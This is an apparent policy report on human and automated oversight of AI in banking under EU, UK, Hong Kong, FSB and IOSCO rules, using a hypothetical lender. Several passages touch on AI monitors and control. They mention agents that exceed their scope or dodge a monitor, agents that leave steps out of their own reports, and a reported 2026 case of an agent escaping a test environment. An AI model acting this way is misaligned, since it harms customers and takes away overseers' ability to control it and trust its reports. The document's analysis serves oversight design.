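The lender could strengthen this design by holding all refusals for a few hours. Staff who discovered a fault at noon could then reverse the morning's refusals before applicants received them, which would partly address AESIA's concern about effects that are hard to undo. Staff should also be able to open any unflagged file and change the monitor's threshold without asking the vendor. The lender would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for the decisions that no one reads.

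**In the last design, no person follows individual decisions.** The monitor checks every decision and can halt the credit model, while a credit committee sets limits and studies monthly refusal rates. The only human oversight is human-in-command. *In Principle* notes that this form of oversight, like human-on-the-loop, allows a firm to fully automate a process.

The committee's members are natural persons, and the lender could give them training and authority. But at 50,000 decisions a day, the model could make 1.5 million between monthly reports. If the committee learns in February that the model mishandled parental leave throughout January, it has not overseen the model effectively while the model was in use. Its members also cannot override the model "in any particular situation" if they have no access to the files. For a credit system, this design probably breaches Article 14 if the lender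 built the model, and Article 26 if it bought a model whose instructions called for closer oversight.

The lender could fix much of this without returning to mass review by assigning a few trained employees to watch live figures while the model makes decisions. They would have access to any file and the power to stop both the model and the monitor. They would have to investigate if, for example, the monitor flagged nothing all morning, but they would not need to read a fixed number of decisions.

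## The United Kingdom and Hong Kong: accountable managers and supervised trials

Financial regulators in the United Kingdom and Hong Kong have no general rule that a person must review each automated decision. The AI Act sets out what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, while these regulators rely more on establishing in advance who will be accountable for a failure and on following banks closely as they try out new systems. British lenders must still give customers the safeguards that data protection law attaches to solely automated decisions, including human intervention on request.

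### The Senior Managers and Certification Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to hold individual bankers responsible for decisions that had passed through several committees. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers insurers and most other financial firms.

A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints a senior manager, such as a chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations. It must also give the regulator a statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the statements show which manager was responsible for the area where the breach happened. The regulator can then penalise that manager under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to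 prevent the breach.

The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers, including those who approve trading algorithms. The firm itself must confirm at least once a year that these staff are fit for their jobs.

Suppose the imaginary lender is British, and a software update stops its monitor from flagging the files of self-employed applicants. The lender sends out wrong refusals for three weeks. Its statements make the head of operations responsible for credit decisions. The regulator would ask whether anyone tested the update, who was responsible for noticing that flags for one group had fallen to zero, and how quickly the head of operations acted on the first report. It would not expect the head of operations to have read the files. Written records from the time would be the best defence.

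The regime therefore lets a firm use software for much of its checking, if that is a reasonable way to run the business. But the firm cannot make the software the responsible party, because regulators approve only people as senior managers.

### SS1/23 and model validation

The main British guidance on models is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024. Under its five principles, a bank should identify its models and classify them by risk, govern them, develop and use them soundly, have them validated independently, and have measures ready for models that perform poorly. The bank should also give a senior manager overall responsibility for this work, which ties SS1/23 to the accountability regime.

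The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23, 2023) applies only to firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with internal models, which are mostly the larger banks. A small lender without this permission falls outside the statement, although its senior managers are still accountable for its models.

Unlike the American bank regulators' guidance on models, SS1/23 does not exclude generative AI or AI agents. In slides for a meeting with banks, the PRA (2025) described it as covering all types of model, including those that use AI. A large British bank that uses a language model to check loan refusals should therefore probably list it as a model, have people other than its developers validate it, and keep monitoring its performance.

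The consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) reported from an October 2025 discussion among banks' heads of model risk that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks list, monitor and validate their models. An incomplete list is a serious problem for automated oversight because a bank cannot check whether a system has a working monitor if it does not know the system exists.

The PRA (2025) held two sessions that month with chief risk officers from 21 firms. It asked whether the frameworks firms had built under SS1/23 were enough for AI.

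### What firms told the Bank of England

The Bank of England held three roundtables on AI in late 2025, one for smaller and UK-focused banks, one for banks of global importance and one for insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records what the firms said without naming them. Most firms saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic.

Several firms said their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns its inputs into outputs. With a credit model that uses twelve variables, they can check that a higher income raises the score and ask why a longer tenancy lowers it. They cannot do this with a language model, but they can run 5,000 old applications through it, change one detail at a time and see whether the results make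 sense.

The firms also said agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several suggested risk management should focus more on testing, monitoring and setting limits on what a whole system does.

Firms would save money if supervisors accepted their proposal, and the Bank's record contains no test results to support it. The practical point about language models is still strong. But the proposal would make monitors more important, and a monitor that runs on a language model is as hard to validate as the system it checks. Outcome tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

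A shortage of AI expertise makes this harder. The firms said their second-line risk functions, which independently check the risks that business units take, were cautious about AI, partly because people with AI skills were scarce. The firms disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable. A bank that replaced its file reviewers with a monitor would need people with those skills to test the monitor.

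The Bank of England published these views without adopting them. In a 2024 letter to the government, it said its framework had proved well equipped to deal with firms' use of AI. In May 2026 the trade publication Risk.net reported that officials from the Bank and the FSB thought overall accountability more important than a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). These remarks do not change any rule, but they are consistent with the senior managers regime, under which human review is one of several reasonable steps, though for some decisions it may still be the only one.

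People can also review a system before it goes live. Members of an earlier forum on AI told the Bank of England that firms often used software to check for bias during development, and that it was useful to have a person investigate the alerts before the model went into production. The Bank's *Minutes of the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* calls such controls semi-automated.

### AI Live Testing

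The FCA offers firms two ways to test AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power and data to firms that are still experimenting. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system with real customers, and the FCA supports them while they do. Most firms at the Bank's roundtables thought these schemes were enough and saw no case for another sandbox at the Bank or the PRA.

NatWest, Starling and Lloyds told Reuters that they were talking to the FCA as they prepared for the first British trials of agents for retail customers, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. The trials will show how useful such contact is. If an agent can move a customer's savings between accounts, the bank and the FCA could count how often it exceeds its instructions and how often customers reverse its actions, and check whether the bank can stop it promptly.

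A trial like this reveals common faults better than rare ones. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake for one customer in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 customers has only about an 18% chance of including one such case, yet the same fault would affect 500 people at a bank with five million customers. Staff are also likely to watch more closely during a trial than two years later. A successful trial therefore supports expanding gradually while continuing to monitor the agent.

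### Hong Kong's early-stage condition

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises the city's banks. In August 2024 it sent them a circular on generative AI in applications that customers use, such as chatbots and automated investment advice. In the circular, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the HKMA asks banks to keep a human in the loop "during the early stage" of deployment, so that people control the decision-making process and make sure the model's outputs are accurate and not misleading.

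The HKMA also said that, in the early stage, customers should be able to opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention, as far as practicable. If a bank cannot offer this, it should give customers a way to have the AI's decision reviewed. The HKMA added that, as technology develops, it would accept other measures with the same effect.

The circular does not define the early stage or specify what may replace human-in-the-loop afterwards. Its wording implies that a bank may eventually use some outputs without human approval. The board and senior management, however, remain accountable for all decisions driven by generative AI, with no time limit. The circular places this duty on them as a group, whereas the British regime can hold one manager accountable.

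Shen reported in the South China Morning Post article *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines* that the guidelines are non-binding. A bank that ignored them would still answer to the HKMA as its supervisor.

### AI checking AI in the sandbox

The HKMA runs its Generative AI Sandbox with Cyberport, a technology centre in Hong Kong. Banks test their systems on Cyberport's computers and get early feedback from the supervisor. The first group consisted of ten banks with 15 projects, which the HKMA selected from more than 40 proposals. The HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes several projects in which AI did some of the checking:

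| Task | What the AI did | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether information found in money-laundering checks concerns the bank's customer | Answered relevant, irrelevant or not sure | Compliance experts decided the uncertain cases, and the bank used their answers to improve the model | The "not sure" answers were unreliable at first, so the bank added an uncertainty threshold |
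| Compare versions of a model that analyses financial news | A larger language model judged analyses of 500 articles | Collected the news for training | The judge preferred the final version to the one before it in about 70% of cases |
| Test a chatbot for bias | Scored more than 500 answers, some to pairs of questions that differed only in one personal detail | Chose the sensitive characteristics | The bank outlined two ways to reduce bias |
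| Review written accounts of cases | Read all of them | Previously read only a sample | Coverage rose to 100% |

The last project comes closest to replacing human review, and it could find many more problems. Staff who read 2% of the accounts without making a mistake would find about 2% of the problems, while a model that reads every account and misses a quarter of the problems would find 75%. But the HKMA reports only that the model covers 100% of the accounts, which doesn't show how many problems it finds. The bank would still need people to read a sample to find out what the model misses.

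The judge in the news project has a different weakness. It is a large language model, and a large language model also wrote the reasoning examples that the smaller model learned from. The smaller model could have improved partly by learning to write in a style that large models rate highly. Comparing the judge's choices with those of experienced analysts would have been a more convincing test, but the case study does not do this.

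Another bank trained a model to write reports of suspicious transactions. After training on 1,000 examples, the model's scores on two standard measures of how closely its wording matches reports by human experts rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. A draft could therefore name the wrong account and still score very well. The bank can reasonably use such a model to save its investigators time, but the scores do not show that the model could file reports without them.

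Some of the controls the HKMA lists in the report act without waiting for a person, such as secondary models that block malicious prompts before they reach the main model and automated scanners that remove sensitive information from answers. Answers with low confidence go to a human reviewer. This division is sensible because blocking a suspicious prompt usually does the customer little harm, while a low-confidence answer may need checking by someone who knows the product.

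The HKMA made using AI to check AI a theme of the sandbox's second group, which had 27 projects from 20 banks (AASTOCKS (2025)). In *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium*, Chu (2025), who heads banking supervision at the HKMA, described "A.I. vs. A.I." methods for security and quality assurance as the next step. The HKMA also encouraged banks to consider AI in their second and third lines of defence, according to The Paypers' *HKMA partners with Cyberport to roll out the second cohort*. These functions check the work of the rest of the bank, and the third line is internal audit.

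The technical tests ended by October 2026, and the HKMA called the results positive. 卢 (2026) reported in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI* that more than 60% of the projects explored agents. HSBC tested a system that detects faked photographs and altered documents during identity checks. The report gives no error rates, so it is of little help to a bank deciding how far to trust such a system alone.

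Hong Kong is also moving in this direction outside the sandbox. In June 2026 the HKMA (2026) told banks that a growing number of them were adopting or exploring a broader approach to monitoring suspicious activity, as part of a complete overhaul of their money-laundering controls. Banks with significant operations in the city had already submitted implementation plans, and the HKMA arranged a workshop on using agents for this work. The plans let the HKMA question a design before the bank depends on it.

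### The 2026 paper on AI agents

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA announced a framework for AI in banking, built on accountability, resilience and trust, according to Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026). Its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, said banks need effective human oversight, among other things, to benefit from AI while keeping customers' trust.

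In early November the HKMA used a conference to launch Project SAGE, which studies what financial tasks agents might perform and what controls firms would need (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026)). At the conference, the city's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, said that agents may carry out tasks but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution. Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任* (2026) also reported that the HKMA plans to consult banks through a discussion paper on agents.

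That paper sets out preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* (Contestability, 2026), a response by the researcher Kerry Thornhill. The paper proposes telling customers about the use of agents, offering them human help and review, keeping human oversight meaningful and making agents' actions traceable. Meaningful oversight need not involve approving every action, so the paper appears to leave more room for automated monitors than the 2024 circular does for new chatbots. But it does not change existing obligations, so the early-stage condition still applies.

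Thornhill tests the idea of human review on a fictional applicant, Mei Lau, whose loan requires an income of HK$30,000 a month. Lau earns HK$24,000 in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular contract. In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between Lau's own accounts and refuses the loan. A human reviewer reads the statements and withdraws the reason for refusal.

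In the other version, the agent makes no mistake. The bank ignores income from any contract that the client can end with less than 90 days' notice, and Lau's contract requires only 30. Lau asks why that means none of the income counts. The reviewer can confirm the calculation but doesn't know the reason for the rule, and has to ask whoever owns the policy.

A monitor that checked decisions against the bank's lending policy might catch the agent's mistake in the first version, but it would approve the refusal in the second, as would a diligent employee with the same instructions. Only somebody with authority over the policy can deal with Lau's objection. This is a reason for a bank to spend some of its staff's time on its rules instead of individual files, and to give customers a way to reach the people who set those rules.

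Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that banks have generally welcomed the paper, although smaller ones may find model governance difficult.

Singapore also adjusts oversight to risk. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk management guidelines under which financial institutions would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion. A firm that removed its reviewers would rely more on the AI, which could raise the assessed risk and call for stronger controls elsewhere. Singapore's technology regulator also launched a voluntary framework for AI agents in all industries in January 2026 and updated it in May. The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents* (2026) explains that an agent's operating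 limits include the conditions in which it must stop, ask for approval or pass the matter on. Unlike Hong Kong's circular, neither Singaporean approach depends mainly on how recently the bank deployed the system.

### Evidence for lighter review

Neither the HKMA's circular nor SS1/23 sets an error rate below which a bank may stop reviewing outputs, so the bank has to make its own case. The HKMA says human review is there to make sure that answers are accurate and not misleading, so a reasonable place to start is showing that answers stay accurate without it.

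Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts 5,000 answers a day and staff approve each one. The bank could have experienced employees thoroughly check 3,000 random drafts against its product terms. If they find no misleading answers, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 drafts are misleading, which still allows for nearly five misleading answers a day. The bank might accept that rate for questions about branch opening hours but keep human approval for questions about mortgages.

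The bank should be wary of using its ordinary approval records for this, because staff who changed very few drafts may have been rubber-stamping. Having a second group check the same drafts without seeing the first group's verdicts could show whether they were.

It would also need to know whether the chatbot can identify difficult questions. In the sandbox project on money-laundering checks, the model's "not sure" answers were the unreliable ones because its training data had too few ambiguous cases. A bank that plans to send only uncertain cases to people depends heavily on those answers. A prudent bank would also treat a major update of the underlying model as a new early stage and bring the reviewers back for a while.

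In the UK, the same evidence would help a senior manager show that removing the reviewers was a reasonable step. At a bank that SS1/23 covers, the independent validators should examine that evidence first. AI Live Testing could add data from real customers and would give the FCA a chance to object.

### Can a manager answer for what nobody looks at?

A critic could say that this accountability exists only on paper. If no employee reads the lender's 49,500 unflagged decisions, the head of operations learns about them only from the monitor's reports, and a faulty monitor's reports will show no problem. "Reasonable steps" might then come to mean buying a reputable product and filing its certificates. Naming a manager in the statement of responsibilities would not tell anyone more about the refusals, and a fine two years later would not help an applicant who had lost a house.

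The usual reply is that managers have always answered for work they do not watch. A finance director signs accounts without checking each entry, and the head of a branch network does not watch every cashier. They answer for how they designed the process and how they responded when it went wrong. Regulators enforce this. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised a supplier properly before a disastrous IT migration. Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, takes a similar position with banks. *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (The Standard, 2026) reports that its head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, said it would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a problem with a bank's controls.

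The reply is right about management in general, but it depends on mistakes coming to light. A cashier's mistake shows up when the drawer doesn't balance at the end of the day, and a customer whose payment goes missing will call. Loan refusals give few such signals. An applicant refused because the model misread a payslip usually doesn't know it, and goes to another lender or gives up. The bank can't learn of the mistake from repayments either, because the applicant never got a loan to repay or default on.

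A manager who relies on automated oversight of refusals therefore has to create the missing signals. Besides sampling unflagged files and testing the monitor with planted errors, the lender can lend strictly limited amounts to a small random share of the applicants its model would refuse, and see how many repay. If it did this for one in 200 of its 10,000 daily refusals, it would make 50 loans a day. Some would not be repaid, and the lender would have to avoid lending people more than they could afford to repay. But after a year or so, the head of operations would have evidence about the refusals that was independent of the monitor.

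The comparison with the finance director is fair if that evidence exists, because auditors also test the accounts independently. Without it, the head of operations would struggle to explain to the FCA which steps could have revealed that a monitor had silently stopped working.

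## The Financial Stability Board and IOSCO: AI monitoring as a recognised form of oversight

When no person reviews individual decisions, the manager accountable for them needs another way to monitor them. In the June 2026 draft of its sound practices, the FSB accepted that AI may sometimes have to do this monitoring, although institutions and individuals remain accountable for the result. The final version, dated 15 October, gives stricter advice on AI agents. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global association of securities regulators, has also described experiments in which AI assesses other AI. Neither the FSB's document nor IOSCO's is binding on firms.

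### The test of effective oversight

Sound Practice 10 of the 12 in the FSB's draft covers human oversight. Under it, a firm should match its oversight to each system's materiality (its importance to the firm), risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. An agent that pays out loans would need far more oversight than a program that sorts incoming post.

The FSB sets a demanding test for oversight, calling it effective if it has "a tangible positive impact", for example by preventing harm. Suppose the imaginary lender's staff read the 500 flagged files each day for a month and change none of the decisions. Either the decisions were all correct or the staff missed the errors, and in both cases the review had no visible effect on applicants. The lender would need a separate check to find out which, and could then reduce or improve the review.

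To make oversight meaningful, the FSB suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their oversight decisions. It also wants firms to track when people override the AI, look for patterns, and use what they learn to improve the system and the oversight. This could backfire if reviewers are often wrong. A lender that retrained its credit model on overrides by staff who distrust self-employed applicants would teach the model the same prejudice. The lender should therefore check a sample of the overrides before retraining on them.

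Firms that buy a system should find out whether its design allows effective oversight and whether the vendor will provide any human oversight, for instance when it releases a new version. This matters for automated monitors too, because a vendor's update could change which files a lender's monitor flags, even if nobody at the lender has changed the monitor.

### Choosing among six forms

The FSB lists six forms of oversight: human-in-the-loop, AI-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command, the kill switch and contestability. Firms choose among them based on risk, materiality, the law, technical feasibility and "resource effectiveness", so they can legitimately consider the cost of reviewers.

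The FSB suggests human-in-the-loop where accuracy matters more than speed, such as in approving a health insurance claim. Many loan decisions would fit that description. But the FSB expects that AI-in-the-loop may become warranted as firms use AI for more tasks.

Letting applicants contest decisions gives limited protection against bias, because they see only their own results. A woman refused a loan cannot tell that the lender approved men with the same income and debts. Software that compares thousands of applications could find the pattern, and people could then reopen the cases of applicants who never complained.

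A kill switch can shut a system down completely, but the FSB also describes a gradual change from autonomous to human operation. It recommends that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another. For example, the lender might require staff to approve every loan decision if errors in the daily sample exceed a set rate.

That plan works only if the lender has enough staff. Approving all 50,000 decisions a day would take 521 people, and a lender that relied on a monitor might employ 16. At five minutes a file, those 16 could decide about 1,500 applications a day, and the other 48,500 applicants would wait. The staff might also be out of practice, a concern consistent with DIGIT, which lists workforce deskilling among the risks in the FSB's final report. A credible fallback therefore includes a way to slow or stop new applications, and regular practice for staff at deciding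 ordinary ones.

### Controls on AI agents

The FSB warns in its slides on the draft that autonomous agents can amplify risks such as unauthorised actions and data breaches "at speed". Much of its advice on agents therefore concerns what they can do in the first place. Under this advice, firms give each agent its own identifier and, where appropriate, limit its access to data, computer systems and other agents until they are confident the agent can use them safely. Firms also define which actions are prohibited and which need human approval, such as high-risk actions and steps outside the agent's original task.

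The FSB suggests stricter controls for agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. A firm can require one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It can also deny agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to make the payment. Without payment credentials, the lender's agent could prepare a €20,000 loan payment but couldn't send it, even if it misunderstood its instructions or somebody manipulated it.

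Firms should also watch how agents work, because an agent can reach a correct result through improper steps. The FSB recommends watching particularly for agents that query databases they don't need for their task or read more customer records than necessary. Software can do well at checking the databases an agent opened against a list of permitted ones, which is a fixed rule much like a price limit in trading. Judging whether the agent needed a particular customer's record is harder and may require someone who understands the case.

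### Looking for rubber-stamping

An employee who sends hundreds of payments prepared by an agent may soon stop reading them. The FSB recommends analysing patterns of human oversight and investigating when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, which may be rubber-stamping. It also recommends investigating patterns of overrides that suggest the agent is pervasively misaligned, meaning that it keeps pursuing something other than what the firm intended.

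The draft does not give an approval rate at which an investigation should start, but comparing employees can help. Suppose a lender randomly assigns payments to four employees to check. Three of them reject about 3% and the fourth rejects none. If the fourth has checked only 50 payments, this means little, because a careful employee would have about a 22% chance of seeing none that deserved rejection. After 400 payments, that chance falls to about one in 200,000, and the lender should look into how the fourth employee works.

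The comparison won't reveal rubber-stamping if all four employees do it. An employee who knows about the comparison could also reject a few harmless payments to appear attentive. The lender therefore needs to check whether the rejections were right, and to test the employees with planted errors. If all four reject 40% of the payments and are usually right, the problem is probably the agent or its instructions, and hiring more reviewers would not fix it.

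### Monitoring performed by AI

In its advice on generative and agentic AI, the FSB writes that in some cases "monitoring may need to be continuous or performed by AI". It adds that financial institutions and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of the active monitoring.

This goes further than AI-in-the-loop, in which software raises alerts to supplement the work of people who remain in control. If machines do most of the active monitoring, people may have no part in watching most of what an agent does, and the software has replaced them for that task. The FSB writes that such monitoring may be necessary, but it doesn't claim that AI is better at it than people, define when it would be necessary, or set a standard of accuracy.

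The passage is part of a point about how, and how often, people should oversee an agent, and when the firm should change that arrangement. AI monitoring is therefore one part of an arrangement that people design and can change. The draft gives little support to a firm that installs a monitor and makes nobody responsible for it.

The passage also covers only monitoring, whereas human oversight includes judging outputs and intervening. The FSB still wants people to approve high-risk actions and hear appeals, but it accepts machine intervention in cyber security. In its practice on that subject, it suggests that firms consider AI agents that manage cyber risks autonomously, for example by installing software updates, and says such agents could even be used against attacks by other agents. As in trading, the need for speed makes it reasonable to let a machine act first.

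Suppose the imaginary lender's agents take ten million steps a day. A monitor checks every step and sends one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, to staff. At five minutes each, reviewing these is a day's work for ten or eleven people, and no person sees the other 9,999,000. The draft leaves room for this, provided people still approve the high-risk steps and the lender can show that its oversight is effective overall.

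To show this, the lender could apply the FSB's advice on AI systems to the monitor as well. If the monitor runs on a language model, people should periodically spot-check its outputs for continued consistency and try to make it fail. The FSB also advises firms to assign monitoring after deployment to staff who did not design or develop the system, to promote objectivity. It gives no similar advice on the independence of an automated monitor, but its advice on benchmarking (comparing one model's output with another's) follows the same reasoning. Benchmarking helps most when the other model uses different data or methods.

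In its cyber security advice, the FSB recommends that firms have several layers of defence, because advanced AI can sometimes compromise layers such as detection. A capable agent might find a way to act without triggering the monitor, but the lender still has some protection if the agent also lacks permission to send payments or delete files.

The accountability statement does not identify the individuals who remain accountable. The FSB suggests that firms document who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, for example in a table that matches tasks to people (a responsibility matrix). The lender's documentation should name a person responsible for the monitor as well as one for the agent. Otherwise the head of lending could blame the technology department for a missed error, and the department could reply that it only maintains the software. National law determines the consequences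 for the people involved after a failure.

### Evidence about single decisions

Figures on average performance are of little use to a customer who challenges one refusal. If the lender's agent is right 98% of the time, the customer may still be among the other 2%. The draft offers a partial answer in its advice on records, most of which concerns agents:

| Record in the FSB's draft | What the lender could learn about a disputed refusal |
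|---|---|
| The agent's individual identifier | Which agent handled the application |
| Data and tools the agent used | Whether it read the applicant's latest bank statement |
| Reasoning at each autonomous decision point | Why it treated contract income as irregular |
| Final outcome and the agent's interpretation of success | Whether it counted closing the file quickly as success |
| Human overrides | Whether a reviewer changed the result |
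| Staff responsible at each stage | Who was in charge of monitoring that day |

The FSB says that documenting an agent's process can help staff understand how it reached its objective, "short of full explainability", and can support appeals and overrides. A log of the files an agent opened shows what it did. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that differs from what produced the result.

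If an agent takes 200 steps on an application, an employee can read the full record of one disputed refusal in about an hour. No one can read all 50,000 records, so firms still need software and sampling to find faults that no customer has reported.

The draft does not describe a separate record of an automated monitor's verdicts, but the lender should keep one. The record should give the monitor's version and the threshold it applied, and it should include the decisions the monitor did not flag. For most applicants whose refusals were not flagged, it would be the only evidence of any check on the decision.

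### What changed in the final guidance

The Reuters report in The Express Tribune describes the main changes to the advice on agents. The table compares them with the draft.

| Subject | Draft of 10 June 2026 | Final text of 15 October 2026, according to press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of agents' actions | At appropriate checkpoints, for high-risk actions or steps outside the agent's scope | Clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval |
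| Higher-risk uses | Oversight that suits the risk and other factors | More intensive human oversight |
| Agents as "synthetic employees" | Firms adapt human resources controls to agents | The FSB removed this advice |
| Monitoring by AI | May be necessary in some cases | Press accounts do not mention it |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Only press accounts of the final text were available for this comparison, and they do not show whether it kept the passage on AI monitoring or the accompanying statement on accountability. The reported changes are compatible with keeping both. If an agent must seek approval only at certain triggers, its actions between them still have to be monitored, and at ten million steps a day software will do most of that monitoring. More intensive human oversight of the riskiest uses, which could include lending, would leave less room for monitoring by AI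 alone.

A clear trigger for human approval is easier to test, although the change seems modest because the draft already recommended approval at checkpoints. A programmer can test whether an agent stops before any payment above €10,000, but would have to guess which actions count as "high-risk".

The FSB removed the term "synthetic employees" from its draft, which had suggested adapting human resources controls and processes to agents as firms used more of them. Part of the comparison is useful, since a firm should know which agents it has, limit what each can access and withdraw that access when it is no longer needed. But many controls on employees work because people understand what their employer probably meant and want to keep their jobs. A disciplinary warning would have no effect on an agent, and a year of good work is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle an unfamiliar case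 than of how a person will.

The FSB says firms should recognise that AI agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to The Express Tribune. The same caution applies to a monitor that is itself an AI agent. If a lender told its monitor to reduce false alarms, the monitor might stop flagging complicated files, including those where errors are most common. A manager who thought of the monitor as a reliable colleague would be slower to suspect this.

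The FSB said it strengthened the advice because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Reuters also points to incidents in which AI systems bypassed safeguards. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A monitor that reads only an agent's reports of its own work would be a weak defence against such behaviour, because the agent could omit important steps.

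### Industry responses and the weight of voluntary guidance

The FSB took comments on the draft until 22 July. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) includes responses from the American Bankers Association, the Association of German Banks and the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, and from specialists such as the AI Standards Lab. None of the seven consultation questions was directly about human oversight or monitoring by AI, although one concerned whether the practices balanced the risks of AI in general with those of newer forms such as agents.

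The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents banks and other capital markets firms, welcomed the consultation and the FSB's leadership. The FSB did not intend the draft to be prescriptive, and there is a good argument for this approach to oversight. Requiring a person to approve every action by an agent would make most agents pointless and would probably produce a lot of rubber-stamping. But a broad principle makes it easier for a firm to describe a weak arrangement as proportionate. Evidence about individual decisions would help supervisors distinguish weak arrangements from proportionate ones without prescribing how firms must organise their oversight.

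The advice on agents became stricter in the final practices. According to DIGIT, firms can still adapt the practices to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. Larger institutions and those that use AI in critical functions may need more extensive safeguards. The FSB plans to update the practices as the technology changes.

Because voluntary practices can still influence supervisors, Skadden advises financial institutions to consider comparing their governance with the FSB's practices and keeping a central inventory of their AI. An inventory should list each monitor and the systems it checks. A bank could then see, for example, that one language model checks both its loan refusals and its fraud alerts, so a single fault could affect both.

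### IOSCO and "AI as a judge"

IOSCO finalised its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* on 25 May 2026, two weeks before the FSB published its draft. The toolkit is for supervisors and creates no duties for firms. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, IOSCO uses the term "AI as a judge" for AI that evaluates and supervises other AI, and reports that some of its members are trying it.

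An AI judge assesses another system's output against given criteria and returns a score or verdict. Suppose a brokerage's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day about investment funds. A judge could check whether each answer that recommends a fund also mentions the risk of loss, and pass the 50 worst to an examiner. If the chatbot failed to mention the risk in one answer out of every 200, an examiner without such a tool who read 50 random answers would have about a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong.

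The Asian Banker treats these experiments as a sign that the FSB's approach is spreading. They show that some regulators take the idea seriously enough to try it, but they don't establish that those regulators endorse it or how accurate the judges are. A mistake may also have different consequences for a regulator than for a firm. An examiner who receives a doubtful verdict can read the answer and question the brokerage before acting, while a firm that uses a judge as its last check may send a customer a misleading answer within a second.

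If supervisors and firms used similar AI judges, both could miss the same errors. Suppose the brokerage's monitor and the regulator's judge run on the same language model, and that model accepts "this fund has recovered from every downturn" as an adequate warning about losses. Both would pass the answer, and the regulator would learn very little from their agreement. A few experienced examiners could learn more by reading a random sample of the answers that both systems had passed.

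## How well human reviewers catch errors

A firm that wants to replace its reviewers with a more accurate automated monitor has to know how accurate the reviewers are. In experiments with bankers, doctors and programmers, people who worked with an AI system missed many of its errors and sometimes replaced good answers with worse ones. They did better when they had more skill and feedback. Few of these experiments gave the same checking work to a machine, so they don't show whether a firm should use people or a machine.

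### The lending and hiring experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested human oversight in a simulation of lending and hiring. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending game, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender. In the hiring game, each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. The professionals then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants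 had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and gave better grades to men and to Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI's recommendation strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

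| Group | Average result of the professionals' choices | Result if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 units repaid | – |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 units | 114.9 units |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 units | 119.8 units |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 sums | 61.2 sums |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 sums | 64.8 sums |

The professionals who had no AI did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random, and access to an AI did not help. Following the AI would have paid better, although the table may overstate by how much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, explains that the researchers trained the models on all 528 applicants and kept none back for a separate test. The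 professionals chose among those same applicants, so the models may do less well with new ones.

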